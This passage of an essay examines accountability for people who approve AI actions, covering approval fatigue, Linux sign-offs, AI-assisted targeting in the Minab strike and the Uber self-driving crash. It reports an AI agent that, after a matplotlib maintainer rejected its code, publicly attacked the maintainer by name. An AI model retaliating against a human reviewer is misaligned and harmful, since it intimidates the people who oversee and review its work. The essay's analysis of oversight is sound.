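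Long use of AI may also make people worse at checking its work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to developers who no longer write the code they review and who find it hard to fix even simple problems. Their position paper draws on research from many kinds of automation, and some of its evidence on coding agents comes from users' accounts. It makes a good case that reviewers' attention declines but does not measure how many more harmful requests they approve as a result.

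Counting how often users click "allow" wouldn't measure this either. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful. A perfect approver would allow 99.5% of them, and someone who approves everything without reading it would allow 100%. An employer couldn't use a day's approval rate to tell them apart, and a high rate may only mean that the agent rarely asks for anything harmful. A better test would be to insert requests known to be harmful, in a setting where they can't do damage, and count how many the approver refuses.

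The earlier model also suggests why naming approvers may do little here. With one harmful request in 200, a publicly named approver who stands to lose 9 from a harmful approval has an expected loss of 0.005 × 9 = 0.045 for each unchecked request. A check takes 0.1, so even a named approver is better off skipping it. Skipping it is also better for society, whose expected loss is 0.005 × 3 = 0.015.

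Now suppose software automatically allows the 180 safest requests and sends the approver only the other 20, including the harmful one. Each of those 20 has a 5% chance of being harmful. In the earlier example, checking a request with that level of risk was worthwhile for the named approver and for society, but not for the anonymous approver.

| Requests the approver sees each day | Chance that each is harmful | Named approver checks? | Anonymous approver checks? | Worth checking for society? |
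|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | No | No | No |
| 20 | 5% | Yes | No | Yes |

Naming approvers therefore makes a difference only after somebody has cut the number of requests they check. Twenty checks also take 2 units of effort a day, compared with 20 for checking everything, so a tired approver is more likely to keep checking. But the software might automatically allow a harmful request. The approver would then never see it, and the log would list no name for it, except perhaps that of whoever set up the filter.

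Mitchell and colleagues suggest other remedies, which would apply whether or not an approver's name is public. Developers could add pauses at important moments and design screens that help users understand what the agent has been doing. Employers could train people to notice fatigue, rotate them between tasks, and give them enough ordinary work to keep up their skills.

### What a logged name leaves out

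A log that ties each click to a person shows who clicked, but not whether they read or understood the request. Linux reviews have the same limitation. When Corbet circulated the patch that shortened the Assisted-by line, one reviewer answered "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and added a Reviewed-by line. The patch inserted two lines and deleted six, so that was probably all the review it needed. But the same Reviewed-by line could appear under a patch of several thousand lines, whether the reviewer had spent a minute or a week on it.

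Kernel reviewers usually leave a fuller record than this, because they argue about patches on a public mailing list. Readers can often look up a maintainer's questions to judge whether they understood a change. A click on "allow" leaves no such record. For requests that could cause serious damage, at least, an employer could require the approver to write one sentence on what the action will do and what could go wrong. The experiments on process accountability give some reason to expect this to help, but approvers could also ask an AI system to write the sentence. They would find it harder to fake answers to an inspector who picks approvals at random, as suggested earlier.

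A log can more easily show exactly what the person approved. Blake's withdrawn proposal to add an optional "Acted-By" line to the kernel's AI policy relied on a cryptographic signature tied to the exact state of the code. Other developers pointed out that maintainers often apply an emailed patch to a newer version of the kernel, so the signature would no longer match. A company that runs an agent should find this easier, because its own software displays the request and carries it out. The company could store the exact command beside the programmer's name and block any other command under that approval, though the programmer might still not have understood the command.

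### Asking someone more senior

Requiring an experienced person to approve AI-written changes seems a natural response when ordinary review fails. NetBSD's rule explicitly requires this, and Linux has always sent patches up through its maintainers. A senior reviewer may recognise a risk that a junior programmer would miss, and can usually refuse a change without worrying about their job. Their name on the approval also makes it harder to blame the junior programmer alone.

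AI systems can produce changes much faster than a project can find experienced reviewers. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, a message from November, Torvalds (2026) describes the first test version of that release as the largest ever and says AI-driven fixes account for much of the second. He plans to stop mentioning this because people can take it for granted. He also relays a report that developers in one part of the kernel now fix bugs faster than new reports arrive, so the extra volume may be partly temporary.

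A senior engineer with a long queue is in much the same position as the programmer who clicks "allow" all day, or the insurance doctors who signed denials in batches. The engineer also knows less about each change than the person who asked for it. Senior approval makes most sense for the few changes that could do serious damage, and only if the author has already tested and explained them. When Kroah-Hartman used AI tools to look for faults in the kernel's file-sharing code, It's FOSS reports, he sent the resulting fixes with a note telling reviewers to verify everything independently. This was sensible, because many reviewers would probably have accepted the fixes on his reputation.

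### An agent that attacked the person who refused it

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and the agent then published an attack on the maintainer by name. The person who operated the agent remained unnamed.

The maintainer was doing an approver's job, and was identifiable because open-source projects review code in public. The operator had also made a consequential decision, by setting up an agent that could publish whatever it wrote, but had done so anonymously. Even when an agent uses the same account for months, which makes it pseudonymous, its operator stays anonymous unless somebody can link the operator to the account.

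Most arguments about naming concern people who approve something harmful, but this maintainer was attacked for refusing. In the earlier model, the publicly named approver refused anything with a risk above 10%, because a needless refusal lost them only 1 and a harmful approval lost them 9. If the prospect of a public attack raises the loss from a needless refusal to 4, the threshold becomes 4 / (4 + 9), or about 31%. Society's best threshold is 25%, so the approver goes from too cautious to too permissive. A volunteer can also avoid both losses by giving up the role.

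Hiding the maintainers' names would reduce this pressure. A project could post its rejections from a shared account and keep a private record of who used it. But contributors would have no named person to question, and the public record that makes the kernel's sign-offs useful would be weaker.

Making operators traceable would deal with the problem more directly. In the Singapore Consensus, a report on priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They also call for infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that others can trace what they do. Operators could be traceable without all being named publicly. A website that hosts code could require a human operator for each agent's account, keep that person's name confidential, and disclose it to a court if the agent defamed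 someone.

Linux's rules would have required a person with a known identity to review the agent's code and submit it. They would not have stopped the agent from publishing an attack elsewhere, because a project can only control what it accepts. To prevent that, the operator or the company that hosts the agent would have to require human approval before the agent publishes anything about a named person.

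## Officers who approve targets proposed by AI

Armed forces required a person to approve planned strikes long before they used AI to find targets. Several people usually review the target, and the military can normally identify them afterward. The public rarely learns their names, even when a strike kills civilians.

### How a target gets approved

Procedures differ between countries and operations. In the US military, a planned strike goes roughly like this:

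1. Intelligence analysts nominate a place and build a file on it, with its location, images, and an explanation of what the enemy uses it for.
2. Other analysts vet the file, which means checking whether the intelligence supports it.
3. Staff officers and military lawyers check that the laws of war and the operation's own rules allow the strike. They compare the location with a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools, and estimate how many civilians might die.
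4. A commander approves the target. A strike that could kill many civilians generally needs a more senior commander.
5. A crew carries out the strike, and analysts assess the damage.

When a target appears suddenly, all this may take minutes and involve fewer people.

The targeting process leaves files, target lists, orders, message logs and often video. Investigators can use these to trace who nominated, reviewed and approved a target. But a target list, like other approval logs, doesn't show what the commander looked at before approving the target.

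AI now does part of the work before the commander's decision. The main American system is Maven, made by the data company Palantir. It lets staff plan strikes in a single program and condenses hours or days of work into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The commander sees the finished file, which may be based on data that nobody has looked at for years.

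### What a commander has to answer for

Command responsibility is the legal rule that a commander can be guilty of crimes their subordinates committed. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the commander must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime. The commander must also have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crime or have it investigated, when they knew about it or, in the circumstances, should have known. The United States has not joined the court, but its own military law includes a similar rule.

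The words "should have known" stop commanders from protecting themselves by making sure nobody tells them anything. Those words also make it important to record who received a warning, as well as who approved the strike.

Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which an AI system can't do. If a commander personally approves a strike based on a bad recommendation, a court would judge the commander's own decision, including whether it was reckless to rely on the system. Honest mistakes are often not crimes. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that some violations of the laws of war are not war crimes. According to an article on Lawfare, a national security law website, forces can violate those laws by failing to take the necessary precautions, such as keeping no-strike lists up to date, and individuals who are reckless enough may be guilty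 of a war crime.

Armies can also discipline people without proving a crime. A commander can lose a post because the unit performed badly, and this is often what officers mean when they say a commander is responsible.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Some earlier reports gave totals of 175 or more.

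Public evidence suggests that an American missile hit the school and that the strike relied on an outdated file. Investigators at Bellingcat identified a US Tomahawk cruise missile in footage of the attack, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show a wall between them by 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

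The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack and said the school was on an active cruise missile base. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

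Most of what the public knows about the approval comes from officials who spoke anonymously. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Reuters' sources said the officials who prepared the target files appeared to have used old intelligence.

In July, CNN cited three sources who said that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify intelligence that was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported that the officers did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike. The Pentagon has published nothing that confirms or refutes this.

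### What the AI did

Accounts of the AI's role seem to conflict. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Bloomberg had learned by September that Pentagon investigators listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and stale satellite images. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select targets and that human commanders decide on strikes.

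These accounts could all be true. People maintained the database that still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven could have drawn on that entry and shown the site to an officer, who then chose it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, which may be right in a narrow sense, since software can work as designed and still pass on a bad entry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also believes that a human made the final decision, though this is his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry.

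Even if he is right, the person who made that decision may have had little chance of catching the error. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Image analysts can do that, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

The earlier model shows why the threat of being named might not have prompted anyone to ask. Suppose an approver believes that one target file in 500 is badly wrong. If a check takes 0.1 in effort, it is worthwhile for the approver only if they would lose more than 50 from a bad approval, and the publicly named approver stood to lose 9. In the model, society's loss from a harmful approval was 3, which is far too low for a school full of children. If the loss is 1,000, the expected damage from an unchecked file is 2, or twenty times the effort of checking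 it. When errors are rare but terrible, a commander would do better to order the check than to rely on approvers' fear of being named.

Someone warned that the files are years out of date should no longer think that only one in 500 is wrong. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers had that information, but the person who approved this target may not have.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. But much of the work on the opening strikes of a war can happen before the war starts. If comparing new and old images took an analyst an hour per target, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week.

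The military has since made the check easier. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, after dozens of changes by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Staff must also do more to refresh old targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases itself. An approver may start to treat a missing flag as proof that a target is sound, which would be an omission error like those in the cockpit experiments.

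Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, and so don't get them. The people who decide what to ask for don't appear on any target list, and neither do those who made other decisions that may have mattered. The Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme for protecting civilians in 2025 and allowed less senior commanders to authorise lethal force, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Nobody has shown that a larger team would have caught the error in Minab. Still, the officer who approved the target could take the blame for all of this, as the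 safety driver of a self-driving test car did.

### Known to the chain of command

As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not publicly identified anyone who reviewed or approved the target, or announced any discipline. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, and the military's own records should show who approved it, so the approver is almost certainly not anonymous within the military, even though the name is confidential outside it.

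The chain of command can usually retrain, reprimand or dismiss a careless officer without making the officer's name public. This works less well when the chain of command may itself be at fault. According to CNN's sources, an unnamed general from outside Central Command led the inquiry, which gave it some independence. But the general's findings went to Central Command in April, and if the reports about ignored warnings are correct, some of its senior officers have an interest in what happens to those findings.

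The secrecy also covers much more than names. CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and shown them to only a few officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them. Military leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a major strike because, one source said, it couldn't run alongside the independent inquiry. An official attributed the wider delay to layers of mistakes that went back years.

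Another source gave a less flattering explanation, that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year, military intelligence analysts assessed earlier strikes on Iran, and their findings undermined the president's claims of success. After the press reported the findings, the head of their agency lost his job. If the source is right, this has a chilling effect on people who report what went wrong, which could do more damage than an approver who is slightly too cautious.

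More than two dozen senators asked in July for an unclassified account of what happened and how the military would prevent another such strike. The Pentagon could provide one without publishing any junior officer's name. Federal law allows it to withhold the names of personnel in overseas, sensitive or routinely deployable units from the public, but not from Congress. The senators could therefore, in principle, learn the names confidentially and check whether the right people had faced consequences.

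### How earlier inquiries treated names

None of the following strikes is known to have involved an AI recommendation, but after each one a military had to decide how much to disclose about the people who approved it.

In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had taken off without the no-strike list. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list but didn't notice the match. Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures that ranged from counselling to removal from command. It published a report with the names blacked out, so readers could follow much of what went wrong but couldn't find out what later happened to a particular officer. The charity called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths.

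In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake after journalists showed who the victims were. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, publicly accepted full responsibility. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes), and nobody was disciplined.

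In April 2024 Israeli drones hit three vehicles in Gaza and killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. Four days later the Israeli military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three of higher rank. It identified them by their posts, but a post can identify someone when only one person holds it, and Israeli newspapers soon named one of the dismissed officers.

| Strike | What the military published | Whom it identified | Punishment |
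|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Redacted report after almost seven months | Nobody who received a punishment | 16 people disciplined |
| Kabul, 2021 | Admission after 19 days, then a summary of the findings | The top commander | None |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Summary after four days | Officers, by post | Two dismissed, three reprimanded |
| Minab, 2026 | No findings after nearly nine months | Nobody | None announced |

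Naming officers and punishing them do not always go together. The military that punished the most people named none of them, and the only commander who publicly accepted responsibility kept his job. The Israeli inquiry shows that a military can establish the basic facts and act on them within days, though in this case it was under pressure from friendly governments whose citizens made up most of the dead. A very fast inquiry may also miss causes higher in the chain of command, and World Central Kitchen called for an independent one.

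### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published the best-known account of rubber-stamping in war. They interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants earlier in the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers said they did this even though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

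The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Analysts may not have followed those rules, so the denial doesn't settle how long the checks took. But the published account relies on people whom outsiders can't question.

Confirming that a target is a man can't show whether he is a militant, so if the account is accurate, naming these officers would probably have changed as little as naming Cigna's doctors did.

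### Why armies hide names

The most obvious reason to keep these officers anonymous is the risk of reprisals. In 2015, a group that claimed to act for Islamic State published the names, photographs and addresses of about 100 US service members and urged supporters to kill them. Publishing a home address also exposes the officer's family. Unlike someone who reviews insurance claims, an officer may have enemies with money and weapons. The danger may last for decades.

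Some governments also want to protect their soldiers from prosecution abroad. In January 2025 an Israeli reservist left Brazil after a campaign group persuaded a court there to order an investigation into his service in Gaza. The Israeli military then barred the media from showing the full names and faces of soldiers up to the rank of colonel in interviews. Pilots and special forces already had this protection.

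Prosecution is different from reprisal, because a court may have good reason to identify the officer. Governments reply that a foreign court may be biased. At the International Criminal Court, at least, they have a better protection than secrecy, because the court must generally leave a case alone if the officer's own country is genuinely investigating it. That defence is harder to use if the country's inquiry never reports its findings.

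The third argument is that named officers will hesitate in combat. When soldiers are under fire, delaying or wrongly refusing a strike can kill them, so added fear of blame could do real harm. But a strike on a fixed building from a list drawn up in advance can usually wait while someone looks at a new photograph, and the approval step is meant to prompt that kind of hesitation. An army could therefore give more protection to people who make decisions under fire than to those who approve planned targets.

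Information kept from the public can still be given to a court or an inquiry, which can hear witnesses in closed session. A British inquiry into alleged unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan does this, refers to some witnesses by ciphers, and has published summaries of their evidence. The judge can question the people who made the decisions, but the victims' families have to trust that the judge asks the right questions.

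An army can also release information later. The *New York Times* sued for the US military's investigation of the Kabul strike and obtained a redacted version in 2023. An army could release an officer's name once the officer has retired and the threat has passed. Later release helps historians, but an approver is unlikely to check a target more carefully because their name may become public in thirty years.

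Another option is to name the commander but not the operator, much as financial regulators hold a named senior manager responsible for part of a bank. Israel's interview rules already leave generals identifiable, and the head of US Central Command is a public figure who testifies before Congress. Senior commanders also have better security than operators and more power over how approvals work.

However, a commander can't personally check a thousand targets in a day and, as the Kabul case shows, may face no consequences after accepting responsibility for the result. It would be more useful to question the commander about things they controlled, such as how old the intelligence could be before somebody had to recheck it, how long reviewers had for each file, and what happened when an analyst raised a warning. Publishing the rank at which someone approved a strike would also let the public see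 how far down the chain of command the authority to kill had moved, without naming anyone who held it.

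## The safety driver blamed for a self-driving car's fatal crash

The public still doesn't know who approved the strike in Minab, but it learned almost at once who was behind the wheel when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted a Volvo with its own driving software and hired a safety driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Like an approver, she had to catch a machine's mistakes, and she had only seconds to do it. But she wasn't quite an approver, because the car acted without waiting for her consent.

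### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. Its investigators used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The driver |
|---|---|---|
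| 6 | Had not yet detected anyone | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other" and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
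| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency but held off braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people who cross like that. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's lane.

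Uber had also limited how the car could brake. When only hard braking would prevent a collision, the software waited one second to rule out a false alarm and let the driver take over, but it did not alert her during that second. If the crash had become unavoidable by then, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Volvo's braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

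The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough. But the driver's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving, and her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds.

### One driver and a camera nobody watched

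Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted the system's errors on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded problems on a tablet. The company told the NTSB that this let it run more cars. Some employees heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), but Uber says cost was not a factor.

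A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors seldom watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this driver before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times on her own or with a colleague, had no disciplinary record, and had earned a performance award.

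So Uber knew exactly who she was and had hours of video of her at work. In the earlier model's terms, she could lose her job for using a phone, but only if somebody watched the video. The recordings were far more detailed than any approval log and could have shown Uber whether its drivers were paying attention.

Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division warned executives about the car programme. According to Fortune (2018), he wrote that several drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained. Wired reports that he asked for a second person in every car.

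### What happened to everyone involved

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and doing too little to counter automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

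The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. The agency identified the driver by her job, which was enough to explain the crash and recommend changes.

Prosecutors considered the company first. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The case then went back to the local office, which charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020.

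In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. She had first told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no such use, and the camera did not show what was in the console. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided what she had been looking at.

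Uber settled with the pedestrian's husband and daughter within ten days, and later with other relatives. Arizona's governor stopped Uber's tests in the state, and the company laid off nearly 300 employees in Tempe, including the driver. The self-driving division restarted tests elsewhere that December and attracted a $1 billion investment in 2019. Uber announced in 2020 that it would sell the division for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Some employees told Wired they were surprised that no leaders had lost their jobs over the crash.

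### How the press treated the driver

At first the police seemed to favour the driver. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said it would have been difficult to avoid, even for a person driving the car. The police then published the car's video, although the county attorney had warned that this could jeopardise a fair case. NTSB investigators visited the road at night and found that the video made it look much darker than it was. Polk also thought the video probably misrepresented what the driver could have seen. The public therefore judged her using evidence that the authorities came to doubt, although the dark footage made her look less careless.

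Meanwhile, reporters had found that she had been convicted of attempted armed robbery 18 years earlier. The Wall Street Journal built a story around the conviction. Splinter's *How Not to Write About the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* (2018) criticised that story because the conviction had nothing to do with supervising a car. Splinter agreed that she should have paid more attention, but argued that the company that put her on the road deserved some of the blame.

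The coverage grew harsher after police released the streaming records that June. A Daily Mail headline mentioned the old conviction, the television show and a claim that she had been laughing. Strangers online insulted her looks and her gender identity. She closed her social media accounts and lived in motels for months. A stranger recognised her in a restaurant queue. She says a fast-food chain told her that hiring her would be bad publicity and that she should apply again once her legal problems had settled.

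### Was she a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the passengers don't absorb the force. In Elish's metaphor, the operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having little control over the system.

Much of the Tempe case fits this pattern. The software failed to recognise a pedestrian, the company had switched off a working safety system, and the state had not reviewed the company's safety plans. Yet prosecutors charged only the driver. An Uber manager had phoned the detective on the case, worried that the driver might take too much of the blame. The manager described the company as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

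The NTSB's analysis also supports Elish's argument. The agency wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as the failures become rarer. It described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of this. If most people would eventually stop watching, a company that relies on one person's attention has made a foreseeable mistake.

But she had more control than the metaphor suggests, because she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. Uber had spent three weeks training her, partly on pedestrians who step into the road, and a poster in the garage warned drivers about phones. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Some of her colleagues agreed. One driver whom Uber had fired for taking a photo at work told Wired that what she did was far worse.

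Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when a self-driving car endangers someone. The difficulty of responding instantly would be a good defence for a driver who had watched the road and reacted a second too late, but it is weaker for someone who was looking away for five of the last six seconds. Elish's argument would also fit better if this driver's mind had merely wandered, because starting a television show is a choice, even if boredom makes it more tempting.

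### Telling fair blame from scapegoating

Whether blame is fair depends on what someone could control, what they knew, and what they had the authority to change.

| | Safety driver | Managers who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control: could they probably have prevented the death? | Yes, by watching the road and braking | Yes, for example by checking the footage or keeping a second person in the car |
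| Knowledge: did they know of the danger? | She knew about the phone ban and had trained for jaywalkers | They had caught 18 drivers using phones |
| Authority: could they change how the tests worked? | No | Yes |

The facts in the first two rows justify blaming the driver for not watching the road. The last row shows where that blame should stop, because she didn't decide to remove the second person, leave the footage unwatched, or make the car wait a second before braking. It would be scapegoating to blame her for the whole crash or to treat her conviction as the end of the matter.

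She is no less to blame just because the managers were also at fault. Two people can each be fully responsible for a death that either could have prevented. So her lawyer's argument that Uber should share the blame is a good reason to hold Uber accountable, but a weaker reason to excuse her.

The safety driver in Tempe had both the time and the knowledge to do her job, which makes hers one of the stronger cases for blaming an individual. By contrast, Cigna's doctors had almost no control in practice, and whoever approved the target in Minab may have lacked the knowledge they needed.

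### How observers divide blame between people and machines

Researchers have tested whether observers blame people more than machines, usually by asking participants to read a short story and rate the people and machines in it. In an early study from 2020, Awad and colleagues described cars in which a person and a machine share control. Participants blamed the person more when both made mistakes. In the Tempe crash, too, the car and the driver both failed. But Carro and Lagnado (2026) report in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that later studies of self-driving cars have found that people blame the system more.

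Other research suggests that blame depends more on who broke a norm. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine acted independently. Whichever had broken a norm got more blame, whether it was the person or the machine. In the last of the three studies, participants who blamed one more blamed the other less. So observers may treat blame as a fixed amount to share out, though it need not be.

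People seem to lean towards blaming the human when a story doesn't make clear whether the human or the AI was at fault. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with a teammate, either an AI system or another person. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't show which of them had caused it.

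On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the employee's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI system rather than a human. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the first study, they gave themselves an average of 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. Participants saw the AI system as less free to make its own choices, which left the human as the one who could have acted differently. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

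Carro and Lagnado varied that freedom directly. About 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts to make money. They rated how much the user and the AI system were to blame, again from 0 to 100.

| What the user and the AI system chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI system chose the method | 50 | 74 |
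| The AI system chose both | 49 | 73 |

In the second story, the user only asked for money and the AI system decided to steal it, so these results largely agree with Meier and colleagues. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the person did the hacking, participants consistently saw the person as more of a cause than an AI system that did the same thing. That conflicts with Meier and colleagues' finding that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine breaks the norm. One possible reason is that Meier and colleagues' stories had no chain of command, while in Carro and Lagnado's stories one party was always following the other's instructions.

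An approver's case falls somewhere between these stories, because the AI system chooses the method but a person agrees to it. Observers might treat an approver who saw the exact command and clicked "allow" like the user in the first story. The second story would be a closer match if the screen showed only the goal.

People may blame a human who only supervises an AI, as the Tempe driver did, about as much as one who approves its every action. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments in which 780 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a hospital patient, who then died. Participants held the nurse who operated the system about equally responsible whether it needed the nurse's authorisation or the nurse could only step in when necessary. They held the nurse much less responsible if the system ran without human control.

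When the system in the second experiment was badly designed, participants put more responsibility on the hospital's board and IT staff, but no less on the nurse. However, when Carro and Lagnado added the AI system's developer to their story, participants saw the user as less of a cause. The hospital stories always mentioned the board and the IT staff, so perhaps observers blame the operator less once they learn that someone else was involved, and further details about that party's mistakes make little difference. If so, a newspaper that names only the operator would do the most harm in its first report.

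Feeling that someone is responsible is also different from punishing them. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants spend some of their own money to punish real people who had acted selfishly. Some of those people had received advice from an AI system, some had received it from a person, and some had received no advice.

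Participants punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and more if it had encouraged generosity. They held people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI system than from a human, but did not punish them more. The 7 to 14 extra points in the loan studies may therefore not lead to harsher penalties. The result also suggests that approvers will be treated more leniently for following an AI system's bad recommendation than for overriding a good one, much as the mock jurors treated radiologists.

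All these experiments measured what observers think, whereas the supervisors of the simulated drone, who felt less responsible when they had only one action available, were judging themselves. An approver with only one button to press might therefore feel little responsibility and still get most of the blame.

### What the driver's name added

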